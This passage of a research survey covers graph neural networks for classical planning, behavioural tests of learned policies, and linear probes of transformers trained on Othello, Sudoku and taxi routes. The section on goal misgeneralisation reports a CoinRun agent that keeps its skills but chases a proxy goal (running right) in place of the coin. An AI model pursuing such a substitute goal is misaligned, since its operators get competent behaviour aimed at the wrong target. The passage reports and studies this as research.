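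Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, attributed the extra power to the unlimited interaction between message merging and the readout. If the merging is restricted, or if no node has more than a fixed number of edges, C2 can express every first-order property that the networks can compute. The extra power probably matters little for the planning networks of Ståhlberg and colleagues, because they combine all their objects only once, at the end, and a trained network is unlikely to store exact powers of ten. Even with the extra power, no network of this type can separate two graphs that no C2 formula separates.

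*Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) points out that the theorems apply to ordinary graphs, whereas the planning networks pass messages through facts, and nobody had proved that these networks can compute every C2 feature. The paper gives a counterexample with two objects, *a* and *b*, one kind of fact, *q*, and the goal of making q(a, b) and q(b, a) true. In one state, both goal facts already hold, so no actions are needed. In the other, q(a, a) and q(b, b) hold instead, and the plan takes two actions. If *a* and *b* start with the same numbers, the sub-network for *q* receives two identical lists in either state and sends identical messages, so the network gives both states the same value, even though a short C2 formula, "some goal fact is not yet true", distinguishes them.

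Chen also tested this with 100,000 random settings of the weights, and the network's outputs for the two states never differed by more than 1%. When Chen trained the network on just these two states, its error never dropped below 1, the error a network gets by answering 1 for both. An older design that represents facts as labelled edges between objects does not have this problem.

The counterexample depends on a symmetry that many planning problems lack. A block can't sit on itself, and from the first round, a goal of putting *x* on *y* distinguishes the two blocks. This may be why the network did so well on that task even though its formula includes a check for whether the goal is already true. Still, although C2 is a guide to what these networks can learn, they may not be able to learn every formula in it.

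### Supplying the missing facts

Ståhlberg and colleagues had no trouble with Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, when there was only one package. With several packages, Logistics becomes a three-variable problem. Suppose two cities look alike, each with an airport, a second location, a truck and an aeroplane, and one package waits at each airport. If each package is bound for the second location in its own city, the shortest plan has six actions. If the destinations are swapped, it has twelve. In both cases, every package is at an airport in some city and its destination is a location in some city. To distinguish the cases, the network would have to determine whether the two cities are the same, and messages between objects that look alike do not carry that information.

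*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) supplied the missing information as extra facts in the input, such as which city a package is in. Without these facts, the policy solved 17 of 28 Logistics problems, and only when a rule stopped it from revisiting states. With the facts and the same rule, it solved all 28, though its plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones on the problems where the comparison was possible.

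Extra facts also helped with the limit on distance. In a corridor problem called Spanner, a network with ten rounds solved 12 of 36 tests. Ståhlberg and colleagues then added a fact for every pair of locations where one lies further along the corridor than the other. This let the network find a location's distance from the exit in a single round, by counting the locations beyond it, and a network with only two rounds solved all 36 tests. However, the method adds about 10,000 facts for a corridor of 100 locations, and a person has to know which facts to add.

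The same paper identified a limit that has nothing to do with variables. Finding shortest plans for full Blocksworld problems is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. A network with a fixed number of rounds is therefore unlikely to compute exact distances. When training required each state's value to be exactly one more than that of its best successor, which only exact distances satisfy, the policy solved none of 20 Blocksworld tests. When training required the value to be *at least* one more, it solved all 20, with plans about 4% longer than the shortest where those were known. (Both kinds of training also kept the values between the true distance and twice that distance.)

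Policy-gradient training avoids part of this problem by adjusting the probabilities of moves directly, so the policy doesn't have to come from a value function. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) reports perfect or nearly perfect results with this method in six of ten domains. One of the six was Blocksworld with several towers. The network can't compute exact distances for every instance of that domain, but almost all of its plans were as short as possible, so good moves can evidently be easier to represent than exact distances.

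Changing the training method did not remove the logical limits. One version solved 8 of 22 Logistics tests. Given one extra fact, whether a package is in the right city, it solved 91%. It solved all of them when, in addition, training rewarded reaching the goal without going in circles instead of reaching it quickly. But in Spanner, this time in a version where the agent can't go back for a missed tool, the logical limits did not cause the policies' failures. Training had apparently not included enough dead ends, and computing the values exactly from a table fixed the failures. A failure on larger problems therefore does not by itself show that a network can't represent the solution.

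### Networks with lists for pairs of objects

A general remedy is to change the network so that it can derive the missing facts itself. Giving every triple of objects a list of numbers would provide the power of three-variable logic, but 50 objects make 125,000 triples. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, gave lists to pairs instead, and added links through which two pairs that share an object can update a third. Suppose the input states the shape of each key and of each lock. Key *k* opens lock *l* if

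∃s [ key(k, s) ∧ lock(l, s) ],

which involves three objects at once. The pair network can work this out by joining the pair (*k*, *s*) with the pair (*s*, *l*) and storing the result in the list for (*k*, *l*). To keep the number of links manageable, it joins only pairs whose objects appear together in some fact.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 20 in domains that need three variables. The Edge Transformer is another type of network with the full power of three-variable logic, but it cannot take facts about three objects as input, so it has no results for Rovers and Vacuum.

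| Domain | Plain graph network | Pair network | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Visitall with coordinates | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| Rovers | 9 | 14 | – |
| Vacuum | 20 | 20 | – |

The Edge Transformer's results show that a network's theoretical power guarantees little about what it will learn in training. The pair network also did worse than the plain one in Gripper, an easier domain, where it solved 11 of 18 problems and the plain network solved all 18. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to the large number of messages, which slows training.

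In Vacuum the plain network matched the pair network's success rate, but it took 4,317 actions to solve the 20 problems, compared with 192 for the pair network. It still couldn't identify which robot was closest to the dirt, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The test rules barred it from revisiting a state and allowed up to 1,000 steps, so it could keep moving robots until one happened to reach the dirt.

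The limits also depend on how the problem is described. If each cell of a grid with obstacles is an object, expressing the distance to a target cell takes two variables. If the objects are instead the rows and columns, a cell is a pair of objects, and moving to a neighbouring cell involves a third. On small grids described by rows and columns, the plain network solved 60% of the tests and the pair network solved all of them. The plain network could estimate the target's distance in rows and columns but could not account for the obstacles.

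### Looking several moves ahead

Keeping a list for every pair of objects becomes impractical when there are hundreds of objects. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network's design and adds a short search. The search starts from the current state and keeps only states that contain a fact not yet seen in that search. The network scores these states, and the policy carries out all the moves leading to the best one. If the search has already found a robot's route to the dirt, the network only has to score the resulting state and does not need a three-variable formula for the route.

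They also changed the network's input. Earlier versions processed each possible next state separately. The new version treats every state found by the search as an extra object, linked to the facts that would change, so the network can compare all the states in one pass. The input also marks whether each goal fact is already true, which addresses the weakness behind Chen's counterexample.

Their results make it possible to separate the contributions of the search and the new input format. Each number is out of 100 test problems:

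| Domain | New format, single moves | Search, old format | Search and new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics | 70 | 0 | 97 |
| Satellite | 54 | 26 | 100 |

In Grid, the improvement came from the search. In Logistics, the search was useless without the new format, which accounted for most of the improvement. Looking ahead does reduce what the network has to represent, as Aichmüller and colleagues say, but this does not explain all of the improvement.

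The combined method solved 668 of the 900 problems in the 2023 International Planning Competition's learning track, while LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 586. In Blocksworld, the network trained on problems with at most 20 blocks and solved every test problem, the largest of which had 488. In Rovers, it solved 67 of 90 problems, compared with 78 for LAMA and 27 for an earlier network that considered single moves. The networks' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tested five saved versions of each network and reported the best.

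These scores are also harder to interpret as evidence about the network. A plain graph network that found the shortest plan must have learned something about distances. Here the search does part of the distance computation, so a solved Rovers problem no longer implies that the network can identify the closest vehicle.

Looking ahead did not help with Sokoban. The combined method solved 13 of 90 problems, all from the easiest third, while LAMA solved 44. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to Sokoban's difficulty, which makes it hard to learn a value function good enough to replace a full search.

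## Behavioural tests of what a policy has learned

Behavioural tests use only a network's outputs, and very different calculations can produce the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a plan, a goal or an accurate map would produce but simpler habits would not.

### Patterns in Rubik's cube solutions

*Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCube, which solves the ordinary 3×3×3 cube. Its network, trained without any human solutions, estimates how good a position is and suggests moves. A tree search uses both while applying the cube's real rules. DeepCube was tested on 640 cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns, and solved every one within an hour.

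They then counted every run of three consecutive moves in the solutions. The fourteen most common all had the form *a*, *b*, undo *a*, such as turning the right face, turning the top, and turning the right face back. The cube has twenty pieces that can change places, and one turn moves eight of them. Three turns of different faces can disturb sixteen, but *a*, *b*, undo *a* disturbs only eight, because any piece that *b* leaves alone returns to its place when the third move reverses the first. The move *a* determines which eight pieces *b* will act on. This is useful late in a solution, when most of the cube is finished and a careless turn would spoil it.

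The pattern is not a coincidence, since only 96 of the 1,728 possible triplets have this form with *a* and *b* on adjoining faces. But McAleer and colleagues compared these triplets only with other triplets in DeepCube's own solutions. They had also run a conventional solver on the same 640 cubes, and counting its triplets would have shown whether the pattern was specific to DeepCube.

Any solver that finishes part of the cube and then protects it would probably show this pattern, and DeepCube often worked this way. It tended to complete a 2×2×2 corner about halfway through and then pair up the remaining corners and edges, much as expert human solvers do. A solver that always finds the shortest solution needs the pattern less, since it doesn't have to keep finished parts together.

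The count also covers the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the network and how much from the search, which examined 1,136 positions per cube on average. To credit the network, one would want to see the same triplets in the moves it suggests without search. The absence of the pattern would have meant very little, because there are many other ways to solve a cube.

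### Extra time before moving

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They proposed judging planning by its effects rather than its mechanism, and expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) tested whether trained networks benefit from extra computation by making them wait for up to ten steps at the start of a Sokoban level. The board stayed the same while the networks kept updating their activations. On medium-difficulty levels, each of which a smaller network had failed ten times, the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations were not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

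Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network, with similar results. Six waiting steps raised success by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. The network could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early on these levels. The network also sometimes gained extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every move carried a penalty. Forcing it to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the circles that would have occurred in the first five moves.

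There are at least three explanations for the improvement:

- The network searches, comparing several possible continuations and keeping the best.
- It has one plan, which it extends and corrects without comparing it with others.
- It needs time for information to cross the board, since its activations start out blank and convolutions mostly connect nearby squares. Waiting could then help even a policy made of habits, if the habits depend on distant boxes.

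The early pushes fit all three. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the waiting time with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on each level, and found no correlation. This is evidence against a search like A*, but the network might search with different estimates of which positions are promising. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare whole plans.

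So an improvement shows that useful computation continues from one step to the next, but not what kind of computation it is. A network could also plan without showing any improvement. If it has no memory, it gives the same output for the same board however long it waits, but it could still work out an entire plan in a single pass.

### Moving the goal

The crude policy for three blocks made all the right moves without ever reading the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar defect in trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

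*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. For example, a mouse was trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. After training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

The problem comes mostly from the training levels, which gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

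Even a clear failure leaves some doubt about what the agent learned instead. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the CoinRun results, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right". But its value function was highest just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to the value. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a goal inferred from one could be wrong for the other.

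An agent that passes this test must be using the coin's position in some way. Failure does not show that an agent has memorised a sequence of moves, because it may still have learned a good deal about how to move through the level.

### Larger mazes and different mazes

Researchers often take success on problems much larger than those in training as a sign that a network has learned an algorithm. Guez and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. Their main DRC network, trained on Sokoban levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, whereas a smaller version lost 18.5%.

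*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested DT-Net, a recurrent network trained only on 9×9 mazes. After 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze, up to 99×99.

They then changed the structure of the mazes instead of their size. In training, the starting square always had only one exit. When they allowed several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The training mazes also had no loops, so there was exactly one route between any two squares. Adding loops made accuracy fall quickly, and running the network for longer did not help.

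DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops give evidence about the method it learned. A simple method called *dead-end filling* repeatedly blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the finish, until no such squares remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the solution. The method fails in a maze with loops because a loop has no dead end to fill, and DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Across 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including many cases where both were wrong. These shared mistakes are better evidence than the shared correct answers, because every correct method gives the same answer in a maze without loops.

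Yet DT-Net often fails when the start has several exits, where dead-end filling still works. It seems to have learned a similar algorithm that relies on an incidental feature of the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with a few loops. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks became worse at large mazes, and the researchers could no longer match them to any known algorithm.

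Passing a test on larger mazes therefore rules out only habits that depend on size. The network that succeeded on 99×99 mazes fails on a 9×9 maze with a different kind of starting square, so the 99×99 result is not strong evidence that it learned a general method.

### Unfamiliar domains

A more demanding test is to give the network a domain it has never seen. Most planning networks can't be run on a new domain because they have separate weights for each kind of fact or action. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this by including the domain's rules in the input and describing each fact and action by its role instead of its name. Picking up and dropping a ball in Gripper then looks much like a passenger boarding and leaving a lift in a domain called Miconic.

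GADAR was trained on seven of eight domains and tested on the one left out, with each domain left out in turn. The table gives the percentage of large test problems solved without search.

| Domain | Random legal moves | GADAR, domain not in training | GADAR, domain among the seven | GADAR, trained on this domain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 | 85.4 |
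| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 | 95.5 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 | 41.2 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 | 87.5 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

On average, a single policy trained on seven domains did about as well as separate policies trained on each one. It also beat random moves in every new domain, so some of what it learned transferred. The amount varied widely by domain, and the policy solved most of the Visitall problems but very few in Gripper and Logistics.

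Random legal moves solved 99.7% of small Visitall problems, because the test rules discouraged returning to earlier states and the robot eventually reached the goal by chance. Without the column for random moves, GADAR's 100% on these problems would have looked like impressive evidence of transfer. On small Miconic problems, random moves solved 88.3% and GADAR only 36.3%.

An apparent failure to transfer also needs a comparison with results after training on the same domain. GADAR did no better in Logistics after training on it, so the 4% there is not clear evidence of a failure to transfer. Mangannavar and colleagues suggest that the input causes the poor results. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so a network that ignores names may be unable to tell them apart. Grid is a much clearer failure of transfer, because the network could learn the domain but could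 not solve many of its problems without training on it.

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to transfer, as another comparison shows. A control network that identified facts and actions by name averaged 58.9% on domains it had trained on, slightly more than GADAR, but solved none of the large problems in new domains. Describing roles was not enough for transfer either, since GADAR averaged only 0.6% in new domains until Mangannavar and colleagues added further information to the input, including which actions produce the facts that other actions need. The researchers therefore supplied part of what looks like learned knowledge of planning in general.

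### Two routes to the same place

The tests described so far change the problem and measure the network's success. Another approach is to check whether a network's outputs are consistent with one another. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same moves are legal after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test for networks that predict the next move.

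"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" criticises the usual test, which checks whether the predicted next move is legal. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Two boards may also allow the same moves until hundreds of moves later, so checking only the next move cannot show whether a program can tell them apart.

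Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. There are two tests:

- *Compression* uses two sequences that reach the same state. The network fails on a pair if it accepts a continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other.
- *Distinction* uses two sequences that reach different states. The *true boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and the network's acceptances define a boundary of its own. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first sequence only. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that reflects a real difference in what is legal.

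The program that ignores the board has a recall of zero, since it accepts the same moves everywhere.

The main example was taxi routes in Manhattan. Each text gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east", and transformers learned to predict the next direction. One was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets. In the last column of the table, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

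| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, but nearly always failed when detours took it off course. The random-walk model handled detours much better, but still failed half of the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's own error rate, looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the true map.

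The distinction scores are a little unfair to the two models trained on shortest routes. A network that had learned every street but proposed only shortest routes would score lower because it would reject many legal continuations. The compression scores and the detour tests don't have this problem.

### Was the map wrong, or the taxi lost?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. By the standards of Li and colleagues, this is good evidence of a causal model of the taxi's position.

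One explanation for the failures is that the model occasionally loses track of the taxi's location, even though it has learned a good map. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. If the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak, the pattern for another can take over, and the model then chooses a turn that is legal at that intersection rather than the current one. This happens mainly on unfamiliar routes. In the map-drawing test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

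Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the model's activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still almost always represented its position correctly at the start of the continuation. A low score can therefore mean that the continuation is difficult, rather than that the model treats the same intersection as two different places.

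Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, which still leaves much of the failure in place. The reply's defence also does not extend to the models trained on shorter routes. In the model trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections reached the 90% standard, so the original verdict on that model looks about right.

Changes in training can also improve consistency. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and it reached a compression score of 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns at once made it better at treating equivalent routes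 alike but slightly worse at telling different states apart.

A low compression score shows that a network is unreliable, which is what matters to someone who wants directions, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a map. A high score shows only that the network treats equivalent histories alike on the sequences tested.

### What a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network uses the state when it learns something new. Their *inductive-bias probe* trains the network a little further on a small set of made-up questions whose answers depend only on the state, and then examines its answers for other inputs. (Despite its name, it does not read activations.)

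One example is a corridor of five squares, with moves left, right and "stay". Each square gets an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and the network is trained further on the labels for a few sequences of moves. If it tracks which square it is on, it should give "right" and "right, stay" the same label, because both end on square 2. Across many such experiments, sequences that end on different squares should not consistently get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Before the extra training, both networks' top prediction was always a legal move.

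The transformer also did poorly on Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks tended to group together states with the same legal moves. In the corridor, this would mean confusing the three middle squares, since all three moves are legal on each.

Their best-known example was a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. After further training to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replied that this result depends on how the transformer is set up. A transformer learned a model based on forces after changes that made nearby positions look similar to the network and limited it to the most recent observations.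 When it had a long history of observations, it instead learned the geometry of the orbits, which predicts them just as well.

A good score on this probe suggests that the state is the easiest thing for the network to build on. A bad score is harder to interpret, because further training changes the weights, and a network may contain the state even though another feature is easier to use. The taxi model contains both kinds of feature. Beckmann and colleagues found that its activations are similar for intersections with the same legal turns, as the results on Othello would suggest, but still distinguish nearly all intersections. The grouping helps, because a taxi that confuses two such intersections will usually still make a legal turn.

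## Probes: decoding problem structure from activations

Researchers with access to a network's activations can search them for a chosen property of the problem, usually with a probe, rather than relying on the network's outputs alone.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a network solves Sudoku, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations record that row 3 already contains a 5. The researcher runs the network on several thousand puzzles. For each one, they save the activations at a fixed point in the calculation along with the right answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If there are 576 activations, the probe computes

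P(yes) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₇₆x₅₇₆ + b).

Each *x* is an activation, and each *w* is the weight the probe gives it. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the weights and *b* until the predictions match the saved answers as closely as possible, while the network stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new puzzles, because a probe with 577 adjustable numbers can fit patterns that appear in the original data only by chance.

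The fitted weights also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of them to the activations moves the probe's output towards yes. For a quantity such as distance, the probe leaves out σ and predicts the number itself. The usual score is then R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the network's activations. If it can decode a property that depends on the input in a more complicated way, the network has probably already done the rest of the computation.

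### Checks on a good score

If a network has no randomness, its input determines all its activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore argues that the aim of probing is to learn how a network organises information it already has. Researchers also need to fit a comparison probe to the raw input, because a property may be as easy to read from the input as from the activations.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned this comparison into a formula. The *floor* is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible from all of it. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

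(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, a probe score of 0.6 recovers 83% of the range between them. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, the same score recovers only 25%. The formula also helps researchers interpret a drop in score. When Garg tested a transformer on data unlike its training data, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell too, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation was damaged.

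A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language network's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and retrained the probes, which could predict these labels only by memorising individual words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced the score on random labels to 80.6% and barely changed the real score, which is a good argument for small probes.

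Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a probe has to find the 50 squares out of 1,000 where a piece has just changed colour. A probe that always answers "no change" is 95% accurate. Another probe finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 20 others, which makes it 97% accurate. The F1 score separates them much better. It combines precision, the share of flagged squares that are right (40/60), with recall, the share of changed squares that the probe finds (40/50):

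F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

The probe that always answers "no change" finds nothing, and its F1 is 0.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

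The researchers first trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that a linear probe could not read.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. The new labels suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether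 a move is legal depends only on whose discs are where.

Describing discs as "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as describing them as black or white, once one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't easily convert one description into the other. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "Black to move" gives the right answer in all four cases. The first probes therefore failed more because of the labels than because of the network.

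Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs have just flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. When they edited the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Late in a game, however, the network often represented the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably has another way of finding them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them represent the board.

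### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

In Othello, a suitable probe label describes a single square, but *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports a network for which the square is the wrong unit for labels.

Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a Sudoku-solving program wrote out for 2.7 million puzzles. Each text lists the clues and then the placements, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. When no placement is forced, the program guesses, and special markers show where it starts a guess and where it abandons one. The trained network filled 97.5% of new grids correctly.

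For the main experiments, the researchers recorded the activations just after the last clue. For each layer and each of three kinds of property, they fitted probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others.

| Property | Number of probes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 0.8 |
| Whether a digit is still possible in an empty cell | 729 | 1.0 |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | 1.0 |

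The last two scores count a group of answers as wrong if any one of them is wrong. The probes for rows, columns and boxes stayed near perfect from the fourth layer to the last, but the probes for possible digits got worse in the last layer.

The directions of the 729 probes suggest why both kinds succeed. For each digit, the researchers measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the directions for different cells. It was about 0.33 for two cells that share only a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 for two that share a box and also a row or column, and near 0 for two that share none. These values would be expected if each cell's direction were roughly the sum of directions for its row, column and box. A digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from all three, and a linear probe can check this by summing over them.

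The digits in each row, column and box do not always determine what a particular cell contains. Suppose there is a 5 in row 1, column 1 and another in row 2, column 4. Moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 changes four cells, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits. A network that encoded only which digits each row, column and box contains would represent the two boards identically. This would matter little if the network also encoded which cells were empty, because the rules for later placements depend only on those two kinds of information.

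A linear probe on the raw input could also get a perfect score, because the network receives the clues as a list of placements, and row 3 contains a 9 if any of nine possible placements is on the list. Li and colleagues call a model learned only if no equally simple map recovers it from the input, so by their standard these facts about the starting board would not count. But the list gives the contents of each clue cell just as directly, and by the time the network makes its first placement, the digits in a row are still easy to read from its activations while the contents of individual cells are less so.

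The evidence for a learned model is stronger later in the solution, at least in puzzles that need guesses, because the network then has to disregard placements from abandoned guesses. When the researchers applied the original probes to later steps without refitting them, the probes' strict accuracy fell towards zero. Most digits are absent from most rows at the start and present near the end, so the cut-off set by the constant *b*, which was fitted to the starting boards, no longer works. AUC doesn't depend on this cut-off. It is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so random ranking gives 0.5. In the middle layers, AUC stayed at about 1.0 throughout.

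To check whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the next placement in each. They edited the activations along three probe directions so that the digit appeared to already be in the cell's row, column and box. The network's score for that placement, which averaged 16.8 before the edit, fell by up to 25 points. Its top prediction changed in about 99% of cases, and when they edited the fourth layer, roughly three quarters of the new predictions were still legal on the real board.

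This is fairly strong evidence that the directions matter, but some of the effect may have another cause. The edit changed the top prediction 99% of the time even in the earliest layer tested, although the researchers say the representation is absent from the early layers. The study also reports no comparison with equally large edits in random directions.

### The 91 neurons for forced cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow also traced how the network fills a cell that has only one possible digit. In the middle layers, some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, lower the scores of digits already present in particular rows, columns or boxes. When the researchers replaced the output of a head that handles columns 4 to 6 with its average, the scores of illegal placements in those columns rose by 1.4 points, while those in other columns fell slightly.

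By the start of the last layer's final step, the right digit already ranked first among the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases. The network still has to choose which cell to fill. For every cell and every neuron in this step, the researchers compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one possible digit with its average when the cell had any other number. The difference was close to zero for most pairs but large for 91 neurons. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron, and the other ten have two.

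Each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, so the digit that was already ahead there becomes the top choice on the whole board. The researchers tested this on 1,000 boards with two forced cells by setting the neurons for one of the cells to their average activation. The score for that cell's digit fell by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit rose by 0.7 points.

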